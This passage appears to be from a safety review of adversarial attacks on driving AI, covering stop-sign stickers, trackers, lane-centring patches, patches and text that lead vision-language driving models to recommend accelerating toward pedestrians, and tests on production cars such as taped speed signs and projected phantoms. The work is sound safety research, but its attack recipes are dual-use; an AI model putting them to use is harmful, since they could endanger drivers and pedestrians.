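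The case is interesting for Burton and colleagues' argument because text is a feature designers want the model to use. A car has to understand "road closed" or "use other lane", so designers can't solve the problem by making the model ignore writing. The relevance of a text should depend on who put it there and whom it addresses. A model that follows any instruction in view gives text too much relevance in the wrong context, even if it reads every word correctly. Training it to withstand small pixel changes would not correct this.

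### From missed frames to a missed stop

All the success rates above are for individual components. Eykholt and colleagues say they attacked the detector in isolation and that the effect on a complete control system is an open question. They expect a real system to act on the detector's output in the majority of frames, but a tracker may act on fewer.

A tracker might accept a sign once the detector has found it in three of five successive frames. In the outdoor sticker test, YOLO still found the sign in 36.5% of frames. If these detections were independent, a group of five frames would meet the tracker's threshold 26% of the time, and at least one of eight such groups would meet it 91% of the time. The car would then probably stop, even though the attack succeeded in most frames.

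But the detections were not independent. Many came when the stickers were already leaving the picture, when the car is too close to the sign to stop in time.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder, but that carefully designed adversarial examples can still succeed. Other parts of the car may help too. A map may record the stop sign, and the planner may slow down for a junction or crossing traffic even if the camera network misses the sign. Radar and lidar can reveal a false pedestrian, since a flat sign lacks a person's shape, but they are little help in reading a speed limit.

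The car's own motion also affects the test. The drive-by videos of stop signs were filmed from cars driven at no more than 32 km/h by a person who drove past the sign regardless of what the network detected. At higher speeds, the camera captures fewer frames of the sign, with more blur, which could weaken the pattern or leave the detector less time to recover. If the car brakes for a false object or steers around it, every later frame shows the pattern from a different position than it otherwise would. A recorded video can't reproduce this, because its frames stay the same whatever the network detects.

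## Tests on complete driving systems in simulation

A driving simulator can test software in closed loop, where the car's actions change what its sensors report next, unlike in a recorded video. But *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on AI in driving, found that researchers generally did not test attacks at the system level. According to the survey, a perception error may not affect the car because of object tracking, or because the missed object is still too far away to matter for emergency braking.

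### Stop-sign attacks on a full driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much attacks that fool a detector affect the car's driving. They selected the most effective published hiding attacks on stop signs, including the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, printed the signs at full size and put them up beside a real road. They filmed each sign from the driving lane, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They measured the detection rate in nine distance bands, using at least 400 frames for each.

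The driving took place in the simulator SVL, on a map of San Francisco at noon on a sunny day. Whenever the simulated car had the stop sign in view, the software randomly deleted the detection with the probability measured for that distance. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of the filmed frames in a distance band, the software deleted each detection in that band with a probability of 60%.

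The later stages worked much as they would in a car. The tracker used a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its past motion and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. The planner came from Apollo, driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu, and standard controllers handled speed and steering. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), ten times at each speed. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

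| Source of the attack | Detector | Component-level success rate | Violations in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0 |

The car never ran the stop sign. Part of the explanation is that the stickers had a smaller effect than it appears from the component-level rates. Those rates are averages over all nine distance bands, including distances at which the detector can't find an ordinary stop sign either. YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Across all nine bands, it missed the sign 71.2% of the time with the stickers and 66.4% without them, so the stickers account for only about 5 percentage points.

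### How tracking filters out errors

At 30 mph, the simulated car needs about 15 metres to brake. To make it run a stop sign, an attack has to keep the sign off the tracker's list until the car is closer than that. Under the attack by Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had the sign on its list in time for the car to stop.

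A tracker typically adds an object after a few consecutive detections and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. The open-source driving software Autoware deletes an object after five misses, and Apollo after six. With a miss rate of 9.6%, the probability that five given frames in a row all miss the sign is

0.096⁵ ≈ 0.000008,

or about 8 in a million, provided the frames are independent. The car crosses the band in 0.37 seconds, which is about 11 frames at 30 frames a second. The chance of five successive misses somewhere in the band is then about 5 in 100,000.

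The simulation deleted each detection independently, which makes long runs of misses rare and favours the tracker. On a real road, the car moves so little between frames that the sign's size, angle and lighting hardly change. Whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. Suppose the attack worked throughout the band on one approach in ten and failed completely on the others. The detection rate would still be about 90%, but the chance of five misses in a row would be about 10%.

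Other evidence shows that tracking is a strong filter. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) report in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that an attack aimed only at the detector needs a success rate of over 98% to affect the tracking results, a rate no attack available at the time achieved.

The protection also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues treat about 6 m/s² as the maximum deceleration, which stops a car from 30 mph in 15 metres. They also tested one of the attacks on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with a gentler deceleration of 3.4 m/s². The car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. At that deceleration the car needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the attack works much better. Between 30 and 35 metres, the attack hid the sign in 96.1% of frames.

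### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which optimises the same kinds of patterns for a moving car by changing which views of the sign it uses.

Earlier attacks sampled every sign size in the image equally often, but a moving car sees some sizes far more often than others. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = L · f/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a car that drives at a constant speed v and records η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of width is

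η · L · f/(v · s²).

The car records about four times as many frames with the sign about 50 pixels wide as with the sign about 100 pixels wide. SysAdv samples sign sizes in proportion to 1/s², where s is the sign's width in pixels.

SysAdv also optimises the pattern only for distances between the car's minimum braking distance and the limit of the detector's range. Any closer, the car can't stop in time even if it detects the sign, and any farther, the detector can't detect the sign anyway. In a purely simulated test, a pattern optimised for sign widths of 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in only 1.0% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, while one optimised for 30 to 100 pixels hid it in 81.1%. At 4 to 5 metres, where the car is too close to stop in time, the second pattern hid the sign in only 6.7% of frames.

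| Detector | Speed | Violations with the original attack | Violations with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average. Sampling the sizes realistically raised them by about 20 points on its own, and limiting the range alone raised them by about 28. The 10% figure for YOLO v5 also required an extra optimisation term that smooths the pattern. Wang and colleagues include only combinations in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, which excludes three of the nine. This is puzzling because they reported no violations with unaltered signs at any speed in their first experiment.

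The original null result therefore applies only to the particular patterns tested, and does not show that a tracker makes stop-sign attacks impossible. The comparison also shows that an average success rate is a poor predictor of whether the car will stop. SysAdv hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62.3% of frames averaged over all distances, less than the 71.2% of the original attack on YOLO v2, but at 35 mph it made the car run the sign every time.

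The null result didn't extend to pedestrians either. Wang and colleagues tested an existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt to hide its wearer, along with a redesigned version of the pattern. The car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of simulated runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. They give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary T-shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

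All these results come from one simulator, one map and sunny weather, and the detection rates come from a phone camera. The attacker also had white-box access to the detector. With only ten runs per setting, a true violation rate of 25% would still produce no violations about 6% of the time. The simulation took only the detection rate from the real images, so it couldn't reproduce blurred signs or misplaced bounding boxes. Wang and colleagues say that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear.

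### Attacks on the tracker

An attacker can also target the tracker, because a few displaced bounding boxes can make it estimate an object's motion incorrectly. On recorded driving scenes, Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking attack succeeded almost every time after fooling the detector in an average of three frames, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time. *ControlLoc* (2024) carries out a hijacking attack with a physical patch designed to mislead detection and tracking together.

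Other attacks slow the perception software by producing many false boxes, which take time to merge and track. The car may then brake too late, even if it eventually detects every real object. In simulations with Apollo and a second driving system, *SlowPerception* (2024) reports collisions or stop-sign violations in 97% of cases on average. Two earlier delay attacks had no system-level effect in the same tests. The tracker offers no protection against such an attack because it is one of the stages that the false boxes slow down.

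Even a tracker that works as designed filters hiding attacks better than appearing attacks, because the rule that keeps a real sign through a few missed frames also keeps a false one. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) describes both broken tracks of real objects and tracks of objects that don't exist, and recommends evaluating attacks by their effect on tracking as well as detection.

### Lane centring

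Lane-centring systems steer a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. A network finds the lane lines in the camera image, software computes a path between them, and a controller turns the path into a steering angle. Lane lines are not separate objects that a tracker could retain after a few good frames, so an error in their detected shape passes directly into the steering.

A single bad camera frame has almost no effect, because the car limits how fast the steering can change. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. On the vehicles they considered, the steering angle could change by at most 1.25° before the next frame. At 45 mph (72 km/h), this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

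An attack has to succeed in many frames in a row, and each success changes the next image by altering the car's path. To account for this, Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict its next position, adjusted the image to the new viewpoint and optimised the pattern over the whole sequence.

The attack pattern looks like dirt on a road repair. It uses only shades of grey darker than the lane markings and leaves the markings themselves intact, so a driver can still see the lane. An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, with the car leaving its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average.

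The attack succeeded more often when the patch was optimised using a model of the car's motion than when it was optimised for varied views of a single frame, as in ordinary expectation over transformation. With a patch 12 metres long, the motion-based method succeeded in 66% of scenarios and the single-frame method in none. At 36 metres, the motion-based method succeeded in 100% and the single-frame method in 50%.

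Sato and colleagues ran OpenPilot in closed loop in a simulator, with a 70-metre patch on the road. They started the car from 18 positions in each of two scenarios, ten times from each position. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. Laying such a patch on a real road would take much more work than putting stickers on a sign, and *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the attack also requires white-box access.

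Some evidence suggests that the effect would carry over to a real road. Sato and colleagues printed the road and the patch at 1:12 scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's camera device. The system output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°. They also installed OpenPilot in a Toyota Camry and drove it at about 45 km/h. For this attack, they fed false lane lines directly into the software instead of laying a patch. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

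The Camry's safety functions did not prevent the collisions. Its lane-departure warning used the same false lane lines as the steering, so it did not sound. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, less than half a second before impact on average, and automatic emergency braking never activated. No car drove over a full-size patch in these experiments. All the experiments used OpenPilot, so they don't show how other lane-centring systems would respond.

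### End-to-end and vision-language systems

An end-to-end network also lacks the protection of a separate tracker, because it doesn't pass a list of objects to later software. It may learn to use information from earlier frames, but engineers can't set a rule that it must keep a sign through five missed detections. The same is true of a vision-language model that chooses an action directly from images. Systems that combine an end-to-end network with conventional checks can keep some protection.

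In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compared two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop in the simulator CARLA. Interfuser has an additional safety controller that restricts its commands. One attack added faint false objects to the camera images, and another imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light.

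| Attack on the camera images | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| False objects in every frame, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 50 |
| False objects in every 11th frame, ε = 8 | 60 | 42 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |

Transfuser's score of 60 corresponds to completing the route but hitting another vehicle once, even though the attack altered only about two frames a second. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller drops in score to its safety controller. Even without an attack, the controller made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time, which explains its baseline score of 74.2.

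Smaller differences between the scores mean little. All the runs used the same 1,130-metre route, and Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in some tests with electromagnetic interference, which was higher than its score without an attack. The blur results are also weaker evidence about learned features than the false-object results, because strong blur removes information from the image.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found a much smaller effect on LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model. They altered the camera images every 50 frames, by up to about 25 brightness levels. LMDrive's average driving score in CARLA fell from 49.3 to 40.0. It drove poorly even without an attack, completing only 59% of the route on average.

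They also tested printed patches on two small robot cars on a model track. A vision-language model chose commands such as "Keep going straight", and a second language model converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without patches and 2 of 18 with them. This shows that patches can make a complete system fail in the physical world, but the cars' control system was much simpler than a road vehicle's.

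Some studies of these newer systems do not measure what the car does. *UniAda* (2026) reports how far its attack changes the steering angles of three end-to-end networks, but a steering error becomes dangerous only if it lasts long enough to move the car out of its lane. The success rate of CHAI, the attack with printed text, is likewise based on the model's decisions, not on collisions.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed patches on a simulated bus shelter and roadside billboard to make three vision-language models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian at a crossing or turning towards a concrete barrier. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5–76.0% of frames. Without a patch, 3.8–6.3% of recommendations were inappropriate. They call the experiments closed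 loop, but they report only the models' recommendations, not collisions.

They sampled 8 to 12 frames per approach, half a second apart, and the longest run of successive failures averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames. If failures were independent, the longest run in ten frames with a 75% failure rate would average about five, so the failures seem to cluster. However, the number of frames is hard to reconcile with the set-up. At the stated 85 km/h, a car reaches a billboard 3.4 seconds after the billboard comes into view at 80 metres, which leaves time for only about seven samples.

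With the patch in view, LeapVAD, one of the three models, still mentioned the pedestrian in its descriptions of 48.2% of frames, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. It therefore did both in at least 16.6% of frames. Using a tracker to remember objects across frames would not correct this mistake, because the descriptions already include the pedestrian, but a separate check on the recommended action might prevent the collision.

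## Tests on production cars and the record of deliberate attacks

Researchers can inspect every stage of open-source driving software, but most cars on the road run closed software. Outsiders have to test an attack on such a car by driving it past the altered object and watching what happens. Four groups published such tests in 2019 and 2020, each on one or two products.

### Stickers at an intersection

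*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S by Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The team had broken into the car's driving computer, so they could feed it their own images and read the network's scores, but they could not read its parameters.

The team first tested the wipers. Tesla controls these with a neural network instead of a conventional rain sensor, and the network estimates from a camera image the probability that the windscreen is wet. The team searched with 50 noise patterns at a time and raised this estimate for one image from 0.01 to 0.82 with a change that people could hardly see. They couldn't reproduce such fine noise in front of a real camera, so they displayed a coarser texture on a television and used the car's responses to improve it. The wipers then started on a dry windscreen.

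Hiding a lane line was harder. Faint noise left the detected line almost unchanged, and the patches that removed it on a real road were so conspicuous that the team expected a driver to notice them. The team suspects Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

Creating a false line was much easier. Three small squares added to a camera image were enough, so the team stuck a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With the car steering itself, the software treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane marking, and the car headed for the oncoming lane. A network that has learned to complete worn lines may well be prone to this error, because the feature that helps on a damaged road gets too much weight when the marks are not a line. The paper does not give the number of runs.

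According to a summary by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said that no driver would encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that the automatic wiper setting was still a beta feature. It did not consider the lane stickers a real-world concern either, because a driver can override the system at any time and should be ready to do so. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "solid work" (The Register, 2019).

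### Printed speed limits on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, engineers at the car supplier Harman tested the sign recognition of one unnamed car. They optimised patterns against their own classifiers, using only shades of grey so that the patterns might pass for wear or sun damage. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they first displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away and ran the photographs through a second network. About 100 candidates fooled that network in more than 90% of the views. The engineers picked a smaller set by hand, printed it at full size and drove past the signs at 30–70 km/h.

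Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. This shows that attacks can transfer to a closed commercial system, but the 40% applies only to signs that had passed a strict selection. It also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which is closer to jamming than to misreading. The engineers could not find the cause of the freeze without access to the software. On the other hand, they counted a sign that produced no reaction as a failed attack, although a driver who relied on the display would have missed the speed limit. They report no answer from the manufacturer.

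### A strip of tape

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras came from the supplier Mobileye. Its researchers had designed four stickers to fool a classifier of their own. On a 35 mph sign, the stickers also made the Mobileye camera report 85 mph. They then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working, and ended up with a single strip of black tape, about 5 cm long, that extended the middle bar of the 3 and still made the camera report 85 mph.

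When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on cruise control, the car adopted the speed limit the camera had misread and began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review wrote that the cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

Mobileye replied that even a person could misread the altered sign as 85, that it did not consider this an attack, and that it had not designed the camera for autonomous driving. Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. A newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car was not fooled, though McAfee calls this test very limited. McAfee also told reporters that the problem was not a serious risk to motorists, according to Fortune (2020).

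If human drivers can also misread the taped sign, as Mobileye says, it isn't an adversarial example. McAfee says many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but does not report testing what number they read. Showing drivers the sign for a second or two and asking them for the number would settle this.

The tape is more interesting to safety engineers than the stickers because an optimiser contributed little to its final form, and a scratch or a streak of dirt could have much the same shape. If a person would still read the sign as 35, the test shows a functional insufficiency that ordinary wear might trigger, though McAfee did not investigate how often this happens.

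### Projected pedestrians and half-second stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) attacked advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with phantoms, which are flat images of objects, projected or shown on a screen, that the systems treat as real. They used no adversarial patterns. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver, issued false notifications for projected road signs. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, projected lane lines also made the Tesla steer towards the oncoming lane. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* describes a version in which a drone carries out the attack, so the attacker need not be there.

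The images can be very brief. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021, *Demo*) inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television standing in a campus road. A Tesla driving on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. On their project page, they give a duration of 125 milliseconds for an attack of this kind.

The car also had depth sensors, which should have found no solid pedestrian where the projector showed one, but it braked anyway. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry" when the sensors disagreed. That policy is reasonable if the main fear is missing a real person, but it means that an error in the camera network alone can stop the car.

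As with the stop sign on a billboard, the system treats a picture as an object in the road. According to the researchers, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because the system had seen an image of a street sign and that was good enough, which implies that Mobileye did not expect its product to distinguish a real sign from a picture of one. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers answered that this had not influenced the braking for the pedestrian or the steering towards the oncoming lane.

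Several of these replies depend on the driver. Tesla's answer about the lane stickers is reasonable for a system that requires constant supervision, provided that drivers do supervise it. The answer does not work for the highly automated driving that Burton and colleagues wrote about, where nobody has their hands on the wheel.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

In all these demonstrations, researchers started with an attack and looked for a car on which it worked, so the results give little information about the cars on which it would fail. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on several cars and reported every result in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some members of this team had also worked on the stop-sign simulations with Apollo's planner.

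Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars of model year 2023 or 2024. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, giving five functions to attack. The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between networks in physical tests, by the teams of Eykholt, Zhao and Jia. None of the teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They optimised each attack on two surrogate networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function.

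The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car approached a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for every combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and as it passes a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

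| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Surrogate network | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
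| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Only two of the 30 combinations had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record failed on all four cars, although it had also fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper. Two other attacks hid the stop sign from car 2 every time, and one of them had the lowest published transfer rate. Results on academic networks were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on which car.

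The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% partly reflects a difference in what the researchers counted. The original rates measure how often the attacks fooled academic networks in individual images or frames, while the new one measures how often they succeeded over a car's whole approach. Three runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. An attack that works on 63% of approaches would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one that works on 37% would succeed three times in a row equally often. Wang and colleagues explain that many more runs would have taken so long that the daylight would have changed. The 84 runs, all failures, are more informative together than any one cell of the table.

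### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store a sign once they have detected it. To test this, they held up an unaltered sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and the stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot. Car 1 showed no such memory.

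An object tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. The sign memory of these cars depends on position instead of time, which suits road signs because a stop sign applies until the car reaches it, even if a lorry blocks the view.

This design changes how the results from single frames add up. Divide the approach into k detection moments, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. If an attack hides the sign with probability q at each moment, and the moments are independent, it hides the sign throughout the approach with probability

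q × q × … × q = qᵏ,

because a single detection is enough to store the sign. An appearing attack needs only one success. If it creates a false sign with probability p at each moment, it fails at every moment with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the car stores a false sign with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If ten moments are independent, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding an object at each moment has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of hiding it at all ten, while an attack with a 10% chance of making an object appear at each moment has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of making it appear at least once.

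| Detection moments | Hiding attack, 90% per moment | Hiding attack, 50% per moment | Appearing attack, 10% per moment | Appearing attack, 50% per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 65% | 99.9% |

If a car's approach is treated as ten independent moments, a hiding attack, which has to work at all ten, needs a 99% chance of working at each moment to succeed on nine approaches out of ten. An appearing attack needs only a 21% chance at each moment, because it has to work just once.

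The number of moments is d/(v · t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, so ten moments correspond to a storage time of 0.22 seconds. Wang and colleagues know only that one second was enough for three of the cars, and their own examples use two to five moments.

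They also applied the formula to measured rates, using a separate hiding rate for each distance band and averaging over several speeds and storage times. They printed the attacks and filmed them outdoors, with white-box access to the detectors. Zhao and colleagues' attack hid the stop sign in 87.1% of frames on average, for which the formula gives a success rate of 45.1% of approaches. For the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2%. That attack hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so a car with sign memory would almost certainly have stored the sign there. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack succeeded in far fewer frames than their hiding attack, but its calculated success rate was 87.6%.

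Assuming independence exaggerates both effects, because successive views of a sign are similar. If the moments were completely dependent, the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of approaches and the appearing attack on 10%. The real values should lie between these figures and those in the table, but nobody has measured them.

Sign memory does not explain all the results on the cars. All six versions of the attacks failed on car 1, which had no sign memory, and both successes were on car 2, which has it. Most combinations of car and attack may have failed simply because a pattern optimised on YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN doesn't fool the network in the car. Wang and colleagues call the memory only one potential major factor.

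### False stops and false speed limits

Going by the arithmetic, engineers should probably worry more about false signs than about hidden ones. The earlier demonstrations support this, though they involved other functions. Tencent's team found it hard to hide a lane line but easy to create a false one, and an image shown for half a second was enough to stop a Tesla. Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on their four cars, so the prediction that these would succeed more often remains untested on those cars. They list one earlier study that tried such an attack on a commercial car, and it tested only one Tesla model.

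The harm from a false stop sign depends mainly on the traffic behind the car. Suppose a second car follows one second behind at 30 mph, a gap of 13 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The second car travels 20 metres before its driver brakes, so if both cars brake equally hard, they collide. A stored false sign is worse than one that appears in only a few frames, because it can keep the car braking all the way to the supposed stop line.

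A false speed limit can last longer because a limit applies to the road after the sign. In the Teslas that McAfee tested, the false limit had no effect until the driver activated cruise control. A car that adopts new limits automatically would not have that safeguard. A limit that is too low can also be dangerous if the car slows abruptly on a fast road.

Memory affects a misread sign, such as 85 instead of 35, differently from a sign detected where there is none. The camera may report 35 at some moments and 85 at others. The attack has to work far from the sign if the software keeps the first report, or close to it if later reports replace earlier ones. Only one moment counts in either case, so memory neither raises nor lowers the attacker's chances. Wang and colleagues did not find out which rule the cars follow.

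Even without an attacker, a car that stores a sign after one detection will store a stop sign on a billboard, or a speed limit on the back of a lorry, after one ordinary error. To estimate how often a car brakes unnecessarily, an engineer therefore needs the rate of false detections per approach, which can be much higher than the rate per frame.

### What the tests on four cars leave open

Wang and colleagues name five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, and say that the four they tested are among them, but they do not say which results belong to which model. Anonymity was part of their agreement with the manufacturers. It protects owners of the vulnerable car from anyone who might copy the attack, but it also keeps other researchers from repeating the test on the same model. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems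 sold in the United States in 2023. The figure includes all sales of the five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

All 30 combinations were black-box transfer attacks. An attacker with access to the car's network, or a manufacturer testing its own product, might succeed far more often. The 28 failures show that these patterns did not transfer, but in an assurance case they would be weak evidence that the networks are robust.

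The low speed may have made hiding attacks look less effective than they are on the road. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 3.7 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it has 22 chances to do so at the lower speed and fewer than four at the higher speed. If those chances are independent, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time would succeed on 9% of the slow approaches and 68% of the faster ones. Motion blur at higher speed could weaken the pattern and reduce this difference.

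The tests also measured what the dashboard displayed, not how the car drove. A missing symbol matters little to a driver who has seen the sign, but it matters more in a car that acts on signs by itself, as some Teslas do.

None of the cars in this section was a driverless taxi. A driverless vehicle has no driver to override a mistake, but it may have detailed maps and more sensors to catch one. Results from driver-assistance cameras don't show which of these differences matters more.

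### Deliberate attacks on public roads

None of these publications documents anyone using an adversarial example to cause harm in public traffic. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the Tencent report. According to Threatpost, the researchers who projected phantoms said in early 2020 that nobody had yet encountered such an attack outside their tests. McAfee thought an attacker could conceivably cause harm with altered signs, but described its work as "highly academic at this time".

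These statements are several years old, and the first comes from a company with an interest in the answer. Press reports can also make demonstrations sound like attacks. MIT Technology Review wrote that hackers had tricked a Tesla into the wrong lane "in traffic", but Tencent Keen Security Lab describes an experiment with its own test car.

The lack of reports is weaker evidence that attacks are rare if few attacks would become public. For a case to become public, someone has to notice the car's error, suspect the sign, examine it before the tape falls off and tell somebody who publishes the case. If this happens for one attack in twenty, the chance that none of 58 attacks becomes public is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. With 1,000 attacks, about 50 should have become public. On this assumption, the lack of reports is good evidence against widespread use but cannot rule out a few dozen attacks.

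Some attacks are also easier to discover than others. A sticker stays on the sign for investigators to find, but a projected image leaves nothing behind, as Nassi and colleagues point out. Stored camera images could help reveal both kinds of attack. The software that Tencent's team examined could save camera frames and send them for diagnosis, so a manufacturer might find an attack that the driver never recognised. Without such images, crash investigators may find only that the car was going too fast or that the driver failed to brake. Failed attempts are the least likely to become known, because nobody has a reason to inspect an altered sign that the car still recognises.

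The record also comes from a period when an attack could achieve less than it can now. McAfee switched its target from stop signs to speed limit signs because cars did not yet brake for stop signs on their own. As more cars act on what their cameras detect, attackers have more to gain, so the low number of past attacks becomes a weaker guide to the future.

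## Mitigations for critical driving situations and how well they hold up

A manufacturer can try to make the network harder to fool, or accept that it will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm. Defences of the first kind are easier to compare because researchers test them on the same public image datasets, but those tests don't include braking distances or other road users.

### Training on the worst case

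Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters θ to keep this worst-case loss small on average over the training data.

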